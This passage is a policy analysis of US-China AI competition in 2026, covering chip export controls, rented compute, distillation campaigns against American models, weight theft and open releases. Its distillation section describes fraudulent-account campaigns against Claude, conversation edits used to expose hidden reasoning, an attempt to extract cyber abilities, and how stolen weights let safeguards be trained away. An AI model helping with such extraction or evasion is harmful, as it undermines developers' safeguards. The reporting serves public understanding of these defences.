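Sales then rose, though most of the chips stayed outside mainland China. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, and a few other companies later received similar numbers. By November about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Goel reports that Chinese companies had permission to use H200s in Hong Kong, but the territory lacks the power and data centres to run many of them.

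Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed H200-generation chips for the quarter ending October 25. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the company said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. If each chip cost about $25,000, the quarter's sales would amount to just under 100,000 chips. Exports were therefore no longer minimal, but confirmed deliveries to the mainland still numbered only in the tens of thousands.

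Chinese companies still want Nvidia products. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. Their combined list price is above $35 billion, more than 14 times the quarter's licensed sales, so counting only H200s misses much of the computing power China may be importing.

### Renting what China cannot buy

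A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time on them in Malaysia or Singapore and sending its data over the internet. The October 2023 rule barred the export of chips to third countries if they were meant for companies headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

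In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to limit such growth with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped how many chips some could receive. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not fully replace it over the next 18 months.

The replacement rule came on November 16, 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H200s. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres that share work, so a Chinese company might rent smaller amounts from many unconnected centres. That could be enough to run models but would be a poor way to train a large one. The rule also exempts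 systems that recommend products or videos, and ByteDance runs one of the largest.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. It makes chip factories apply stricter checks to designers from China and the five newly listed countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It is uncertain whether courts would uphold the limits on renting. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), points out that the Commerce Department had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The department had also backed a bill to give it this power, which suggests it doubted that the existing law did so.

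As of December 2026, American companies cannot sell Blackwell or newer chips to China. They can apply to sell H200s to individual buyers, and they need licences to supply foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that no further restrictions were needed, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

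### How tight the shortage is

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called advanced chips "the one thing holding China back in AI" in an interview cited by Asia Financial. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, partly supported this view in Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). He said the leading Chinese models still depended on Nvidia chips for training, and he expected Chinese companies to buy many H200s "in a low-key manner".

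Spending gives a rough idea of the difference in compute. Alibaba's plan works out at just under $18 billion a year, while the four largest American investors planned to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026, about nine times as much, although the money buys buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Export controls are only part of the reason for the difference, so McGuire's "one thing" is an exaggeration. Chan says that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, also have far less capital, and a company that can't afford a large data centre gains little from being allowed to buy the chips for one.

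Black-market prices show the shortage more directly. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Companies would not pay such prices if domestic chips did the same work, and smugglers can't be meeting much of the demand if prices have tripled. But Beijing is responsible for part of the increase, because it could lower the price by letting in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

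The amount of smuggling is hard to establish. CNA's sources said that small quantities of H200s had entered China through intermediaries, but gave no number. The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. According to The Straits Times, American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether some of those chips had reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The newspaper also cites a report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. One purchase reveals little about the total, but it shows that the conditions on legal sales can fail.

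Renting probably supplied far more computing power than either smuggling or direct H200 sales. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the pace of the autumn quarter, direct licensed sales to China would have been less than $10 billion a year. The Jefferies forecast may include chips for customers with no connection to China. Even so, it suggests that for several years the main restriction on chips was easy to avoid legally.

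Loopholes like this are one reason that a control can take years to have its full effect. Washington took a year to deal with chips with slower connections and three more to deal with renting. Data centres that already served Chinese companies got another 90 days to obtain a licence, so the November rule will not fully apply to them until mid-February 2027. Chips also keep working after a ban, and Nvidia's A100 and H100 were still popular in China at the end of 2025, although American rules restricted both. Anyone who judges the controls by how Chinese models performed in 2023 or 2024 is therefore judging a version that barely limited access.

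### What sales are supposed to achieve

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser when it approved H200 sales, and other officials argued that selling chips would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from trying to catch up with American designs. Kessler said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that it was important for the world's AI systems to run on American technology. Together they claim that sales keep China dependent, pay for American research, and take customers from Chinese chipmakers.

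The first claim is partly true. Chinese developers have built their training methods around Nvidia's chips and software, and switching is hard. But their dependence is useful to Washington only if Beijing permits it, and Beijing has been trying to reduce it. It has rationed H200s, told companies to run their models on Chinese chips, and considered requiring them to buy domestic chips alongside every American one. It has good reason to, since Washington cut off or tightened the supply in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Huawei has also made its newest chips more compatible with Nvidia's software, so developers can switch more easily than before.

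The claim about research funding is weaker. China once provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026), so losing the market could have been costly. But Nvidia said in November that the new restrictions would not reduce its revenue, because customers elsewhere were waiting for its newer chips. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, selling some to China adds little revenue. H200s are a partial exception, because they are older and fewer American customers want them. The extra income would help Nvidia more than the laboratories that build frontier models. Faster American progress also adds little to the lag while diffusion continues.

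Chinese chipmakers are at present short of manufacturing capacity rather than customers, so chip sales to China are unlikely to hurt them. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned to deliver 500,000, but Chan reports that the factories are struggling to produce advanced chips in volume. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's total compute instead of replacing a Huawei chip.

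Beijing restricts chip imports partly because it seems to believe that unlimited imports would eventually hurt its chipmakers. That belief supports Sacks's reasoning about the market, but the restrictions undermine his policy, because the United States can't use sales to weaken Huawei if China decides how many chips come in. Beijing can let in enough H200s to help its best laboratories train models, but too few to threaten domestic producers. It appears to have done this in the summer of 2026, when it approved small batches for leading companies.

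In about six months, Washington approved the sale of nearly 900,000 H200s, equal to around 70 percent of the number of chips that Huawei and Cambricon together planned to produce in 2026. Chinese chips had yet to match the H200's capabilities. The sales would have increased China's total compute by a smaller percentage, because Chinese companies also use older chips and rented ones, but they would still have given the laboratories a great deal of the compute they lacked. The evidence from 2026 favors the opponents of sales, but Beijing did more than Washington that year to keep the H200s from reaching Chinese laboratories.

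### Have the controls built up Chinese chipmakers?

Withholding chips may push China to build an industry that no longer needs American supply, even if it slows China now. Chan takes this possibility seriously, partly because laboratories now work closely with Huawei and Cambricon to fit their software to domestic chips.

Nvidia held at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025, Chinese chips made up 41 percent, and about half of those came from Huawei. But market share can mislead, because the domestic share rises when imports fall, even if domestic factories make no more chips. Production plans are a better guide to the industry's growth. Chan cites a report that Chinese factories aim to increase their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to 100,000 within one to two years. That is only a target, and the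 factories' equipment produces many faulty chips.

Some of this would have happened anyway. China founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 it set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. Yet eight years later, domestic companies had no more than a tenth of the AI chip market. Chan credits American restrictions with turning a long-standing ambition into an urgent national programme, and the timing supports his view.

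The controls have opposing effects on Huawei. Withholding Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win, but withholding lithography machines and TSMC's services prevents it from making enough chips for them. Without any controls, Huawei would have faced more competition from Nvidia, but it could have had TSMC make its chips on the best machines in the world. China might then have had better chips and a less independent industry, though nobody can say with confidence whether it would have been closer to self-sufficiency.

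The controls on chipmaking machines still have a large effect. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. He does not expect individual Chinese chips to match the best American ones in the foreseeable future, but he expects China to make enough chips to keep its AI industry advancing.

If the factories meet their targets, China's chip shortage will begin to ease in 2027 or 2028 whatever the United States decides about the H200. Withholding chips therefore helps the United States most in the next year or two, while the harm from a stronger Chinese industry would come later. That trade-off makes more sense to someone who expects the decisive advances in AI soon than to someone who expects a contest lasting decades. But resuming sales would not undo the boost that the controls have already given China's chip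 industry. China kept building that industry after the United States offered the H200, and it left hundreds of thousands of the chips in Hong Kong while it did so.

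## Copying a model through its answers

A laboratory that can't buy enough chips can instead buy answers from an American model and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. Those answers draw on American data centres and years of American experiments. Distillation requires only the access that the model's owner sells to the public, not a break-in or stolen weights.

### How one model learns from another

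The developer starts with questions that require the skills it wants its model to have. It sends them to a stronger model, which researchers call the teacher, and discards bad answers, such as code that fails when run. It then trains its own model, the student, on the remaining questions and answers.

During training, the student reads a question and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write. If p₁ is the probability the student gave to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on, training reduces this quantity:

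loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

The loss is zero when the student assigns probability 1 to every token the teacher chose, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Adjusting the weights to reduce the loss makes the student answer more like the teacher, including on similar questions that weren't in the training data.

The number of examples can be small. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

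Distillation originally meant a more thorough method, in which the student model copies the probabilities the teacher model gives to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who works on the American open model Olmo, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies don't show customers enough information to do this. Outsiders see only the tokens the teacher chose, so they learn less from each answer.

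A student model learns most when it is trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student trained only on the final answer to a hard problem learns little about how to reach it. Anthropic considers reasoning transcripts the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

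### What transfers, and why it is cheap

Distillation is cheap because a copier skips the failed experiments and can reuse the answer to an expensive query many times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that this reuse was the attraction. Lambert adds that a company can pay for answers as it needs them, whereas a large cluster of chips requires a huge upfront commitment. This makes distillation especially useful to a company that has money but can't get chips.

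Distilled answers help most with skills that are new to the student model, so in early 2026 Chinese laboratories turned to Claude for answers on agentic tasks, which are long tasks that a model completes using software tools. Lambert expected Claude's answers to become less valuable as other models learned to do these tasks.

Researchers have often found that adding a teacher's answers makes a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Distillation is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Most of the compute in that stage goes to the model's own attempts at problems, which another model's attempts can't replace. A teacher can still write the problems or grade the results, so distillation can help with this stage, but it can't replace most of the compute.

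Safeguards may not transfer either. A student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes refusals, and a developer collecting examples of good programming has little reason to collect refusals too.

A copier can still overtake the model it copies. Lambert notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the company's larger Opus model, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well.

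### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China. In the letter, excerpted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the company accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and said that Chinese firms used unauthorised resellers to get around its controls. The same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English.

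Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail, attributing more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

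By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories and reporting far higher counts. The later figures in the table come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Laboratory | Exchanges in Anthropic's February report | Exchanges in its September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | More than 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million, May to July |
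| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | More than 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Accused, but Infobae gives no count |

The increase may partly reflect Anthropic getting better at spotting these campaigns. But the defences it announced in February did not stop them.

The US government made a broader accusation in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six firms, said that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy, "not merely a supplement." They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of obtaining the distilled data.

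Beijing rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The Straits Times reports that in private talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's September report, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

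Beijing is right that the technique is standard. American companies distil their own models, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. The stronger complaint is about fraud, since Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

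Anthropic also has a lot to gain from the accusation. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it has consistently supported export restrictions, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes. In its February post, Anthropic defended those restrictions by arguing that Chinese progress depends heavily on distilling American models and so doesn't show that the chip controls have failed. Anthropic has also faced its own dispute over copying, and agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Its counts may still be accurate, but outsiders can't check them without the company's records.

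### The dispute over Kimi K3

The sharpest argument began after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being caught. The September advisory repeated the charge, saying Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

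Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show whether it did. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes only one distillation case involving models of the Fable or Mythos class. That case could be Z.ai's, because Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities and gave up because the model's defences were too strong, while Moonshot secretly sent about 300,000 of its customers' queries to Claude over ten days, mostly to Opus. But Anthropic published only selected cases, so Moonshot may have copied Fable in a campaign that the report left out.

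Watermarks would show that a model had trained on American models' output, but not how much it had gained from that training. Moonshot likely distilled Claude on a large scale, but the evidence that Fable in particular made Kimi K3 strong is much weaker.

### How much distillation explains

The three agencies inferred how important distillation was from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a lab can collect a lot of data and benefit only modestly from it. Parts of the advisory are also careless about dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. GPT-5 could have contributed to later updates, but not to the original R1.

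Lambert tried to estimate how much the data described in Anthropic's February report could have helped. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. If each Moonshot and MiniMax exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens in the stage of training where such data is most useful, so that much data could improve a model. Even so, Lambert doubted that it was crucial to the laboratories' abilities, or that anyone could easily express the benefit as months of progress.

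The September counts weaken that conclusion somewhat. At the same length each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Much of that could be repetitive, but Alibaba is unlikely to have made such an effort to collect data it considered worthless.

There is also good evidence that Chinese labs do original work. Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions for fraud, credits DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he thinks Moonshot invented its own method for coordinating many AI agents. He concludes that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

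*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, tracks the gap between US and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by that November. The earliest campaigns in the advisory date from late 2024, so much of the narrowing may have come before them, and the gap widened while they continued. This timing makes it hard to see distillation as the main cause of the narrowing. But earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP warns that the scores can't separate copying from Chinese developers' own progress. The report's counts of exchanges come from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm the company's figures.

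Nobody has measured what would happen to a Chinese laboratory that lost access to American models' answers. The evidence better supports the view that distillation is a useful shortcut than that the whole industry depends on it. A shortcut can still affect the lead. If distillation accounted for a third of diffusion in the earlier numerical example, ending it would eventually lengthen the lag from six months to nine.

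### Selling a model and giving it away

A developer that sold no access to its models would leak no answers, but it would also lose the money that pays for its next model. Selling access exposes the model to anyone who can pass as an ordinary customer. Distillers often pay for access. The Tribune reports that Anthropic says its defences have cost it significant revenue and turned away trillions of tokens of traffic.

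The company and the country may weigh this trade-off differently. If one American developer stops selling its best model, the whole American lead is safer, but that developer alone loses the income. Its customers and the distillers can both move to a competitor. Z.ai made a similar switch between Anthropic's own models when it gave up on Fable and turned to Opus 4.6. Lambert thinks no leading laboratory will stop selling direct access soon.

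Companies have therefore looked for defences that let them keep most of their customers. Identity checks burden people who have trouble proving who they are. In February, Anthropic tightened checks on education accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited those programmes most. Sharing warning signs among companies burdens ordinary users less, since most never notice it, but if one company wrongly flags a customer, that customer could have trouble at the others too.

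Hiding a model's reasoning affects more people, because users lose a way to see how it reached an answer and developers may have to rebuild software that relied on the old system. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some newer models reject requests that change earlier parts of a conversation. Distillers had used such changes to expose the reasoning, but legitimate programs also make them, for example to shorten a long conversation. Developers can tell the system to drop the protected reasoning, but then the model may need to generate much more text.

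Automatic filters also make mistakes. Anthropic says that its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, which could still mean almost 1,000 refusals for a business that sends a million. Since September 24, it has charged for some blocked requests, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that an innocent customer can therefore pay for an answer that never arrives. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is riskier because a legitimate customer might rely on a subtly worse answer, whereas a refusal at least makes it clear that something has gone wrong.

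Delaying a release or limiting it to chosen customers protects the model best but burdens the public most, because everyone else has to wait. Sanctions would not restrict users of American models, but they could disrupt the many American businesses that run Chinese ones. In July, Bessent raised the possibility of putting offenders on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. By mid-October, Washington had not listed any organisation over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Fedasiuk proposes punishing industrial-scale fraud rather than distillation itself, which would spare developers who use the technique honestly.

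### The fall in extraction

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026), Anthropic cites "early evidence" that its newer defences cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. In The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company says distillers now extract between a tenth and a hundredth as many tokens of Claude's reasoning as before.

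That is a large drop in the most valuable data, but it covers only Claude and relies on Anthropic's own measurements. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that distillers may have turned to other companies' models. They can also buy records of conversations from services with legitimate access, which is much harder to block. Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its defences will last.

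The first sign of an effect on Chinese models came in late November. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person expected the new limits on renting chips to delay the model further. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that week by building on an existing model.

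One anonymous account of one late model is weak evidence, and the full effect will take longer to appear. Chinese laboratories still have the answers they collected before the defences improved, including those from Alibaba's very large campaign that summer, so the first Chinese models trained largely without fresh access to Claude's reasoning probably won't come out until 2027.

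## Theft, open release and the movement of researchers

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the model itself, not just the imitation that distillation produces. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the finished model, which cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

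A thief can also do things that a paying customer can't. Nobody monitors the requests, so the thief can ignore the developer's rules and train the safeguards away. With the weights, the thief can see the full next-token probabilities that companies hide from customers.

### Stolen models and stolen ideas

A thief might instead take a research idea, such as a way to train an equally good model with less compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND report, estimates that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 because of better methods.

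The two kinds of theft affect a lead differently. In the earlier numerical example, the leader gains 1 point a month and the follower trails by 6 points. If the follower stole the leader's newest model, the gap would close at once. But the follower's research would be no faster, so the leader would start to pull away again. Half the gap would return in about five months, and four fifths within a year. The effect would last longer if the stolen model were good enough to speed up the follower's research.

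A stolen idea helps less at first, but it helps with every model the follower trains afterwards. An idea that halves the compute needed for training helps the follower about as much as doubling its supply of chips. The benefit lasts until the follower would have discovered the idea or read about it anyway.

Neither kind of theft provides chips, so chip controls reduce what a thief can gain. A country with few chips could run only a limited number of copies of a stolen model and would still need a large cluster to train the next one.

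Weights are easier to protect than ideas. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few servers and watch for unusually large transfers. An employee may be able to explain an idea in one conversation, and many employees need to know it to do their jobs. Someone who obtains the weights can also learn some of the ideas behind them, so a company that guards its ideas still has to protect its weights.

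### How secure the laboratories are

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and defined five levels of security. Each level describes the attackers that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees |
| 4 | Leading states' cyber agencies in their routine operations |
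| 5 | The most capable of those agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

Laboratories do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops, but expected companies to phase this out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five-level scale to ideas. They think most frontier developers may already take the precautions required at the lower levels, and that developers could start on level 3 immediately. Levels 4 and 5 might require government help and years of preparation.

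Work on level 5 was still at the design stage in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers only a first version of the requirements for AI data centres. Probably no laboratory had reached level 5 by the end of the year, so a government that made stealing a frontier model a top priority would have had a good chance of succeeding.

This makes the American lead more fragile than the lag of four to nine months suggests. The lag is some reassurance, because if a Chinese company had been selling a stolen frontier model, it would have appeared to catch up suddenly. But a government could use a stolen model in secret, and public tests would not reveal it.

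By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples were models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had lived in the United States since 2010, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and stole ideas from the company. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer.

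In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. One of its documents described his experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors claimed that an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google so that he would appear to be at work while he promoted Zhisuan in China.

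In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He found no sign that any of Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the state, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, about twice the top of the standard range.

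The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus (which had invested in Zhisuan) and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. Beijing promised to respond and said China's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

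The case is weak evidence of how much theft has helped China. Prosecutors proved that Ding took the files, but a plan to replicate Google's system doesn't show that anyone built a working copy. Even a working copy would only have helped a Chinese company make better use of the chips it already had.

The case is more useful as evidence about security. Ding copied files for almost a year, which a company at level 3 should have been able to stop. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google detected and reported the theft but could not get the information back. Looking for foreign agents might not have helped, since the trial evidence pointed to a man who wanted to start a company.

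### What secrecy costs

The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, which means giving employees only the information they need for their own work. This limits what one person can steal, but it also slows research, because teams can't learn from experiments they don't know about. At the highest levels of security, a company might need isolated buildings, government-style background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

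Such rules make hiring harder. Researchers build their reputations through papers and talks, and some good candidates will prefer an employer that allows them. Others will fail the checks. Secrecy also means fewer outsiders can spot mistakes in a company's methods or test its safety claims.

Whether stricter secrecy is worthwhile depends on how much diffusion it prevents. In the earlier example, rules that cut diffusion by a tenth would lengthen the catch-up time only if they slowed the leader's own work by less than about 15 percent. Rules that halved diffusion would lengthen it even if they also halved the leader's speed. These figures cover only the effect on the lead, not the other drawbacks of slower progress.

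A company can protect some assets more strictly than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2, because it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. That seems a sensible place to start, because strict rules for a few servers disrupt research much less than strict rules for every conversation.

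### Giving models away

Publishing a model's weights gives every rival the same files a thief would have taken, and the developer can't undo it. RAND points out that once a model is public, there is no reason to guard individual copies.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks American companies should publish more models anyway. On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model designed to run on a personal computer. According to Reuters, Zuckerberg called for the United States to lower barriers to open models so that American ones could compete better with Chinese ones. He also complained that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). The Trump administration had made a related argument in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, saying that open models could become global standards in business and research,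 so the United States needed leading open models built on American values.

A model can become a standard because developers build products around it. They learn its quirks, write tools for it and train it further on their own data, so they would have to redo some of that work to switch models. If the first good model they can afford is Chinese, they may stay with Chinese models. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that this is already happening in countries where Chinese models are cheap and American alternatives are scarce.

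The objection to American open models is that they give Chinese laboratories a free starting point. DeepSeek has used one, Meta's Llama. In January 2025 it trained versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own R1 model and published the results, according to the company summary reprinted in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025). But these were smaller companions to R1, and DeepSeek itself trained R1's base model, on 14.8 trillion tokens.

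An open release helps a rival mainly if the model is better than what the rival already has. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, so a model small enough to run on a laptop, such as Muse Glimmer, offered Moonshot or DeepSeek little. Publishing the best American model, however, would close the whole capability gap for a time. An American developer could wait to publish a model until Chinese laboratories had matched it, which would usually take four to nine months by the measurements from 2026. The developer would then gain users abroad and give away little of its lead, though the model might still reveal some useful methods.

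Waiting also has a disadvantage, because a model that only matches Chinese ones is less attractive than one that beats them, particularly if the Chinese models have been available for free in the meantime. An American developer might still win customers who distrust Chinese software, but it would be unlikely to set the standard through quality alone.

Earlier in 2026 Meta refused to publish the weights of its stronger Muse Spark model, citing safety, and later promised to open a version of it, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Safety is a separate concern from keeping the lead, because criminals and terrorists can download an open model as easily as a Chinese laboratory can. Some theorists argue that complete openness would remove the incentive to race.

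### American products built on Chinese models

American developers also use Chinese models. Jensen Huang said in July 2026 that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones, according to Fedasiuk. Washington is divided over this, and some officials and analysts want to restrict or ban Chinese models because of security risks and alleged theft. Many software engineers oppose a ban because they already rely on the models.

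A start-up that builds on Kimi or Qwen gets a capable model for the price of running it. These models help the American lead much less, since OpenAI and Anthropic already have better ones. Those companies can study the methods that Chinese laboratories publish, but they need the weights less. The free models may even reduce the lead slightly, because customers who switch to them stop paying the American companies that build frontier models.

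China also has less control over these users than the United States has over the buyers of its chips. It can stop publishing new models, but it can't take back the ones people have downloaded. An American ban on these models would be costly for the start-ups and would barely affect Chinese laboratories' research. It would make more sense as protection against unsafe software than as a way to slow China down.

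Models can also pass from one country to the other and back. DeepSeek trained Llama, an American model, on answers from its own R1 and released the improved version, which Americans could download. Counting only what flows from the United States to China leaves out what Americans got back.

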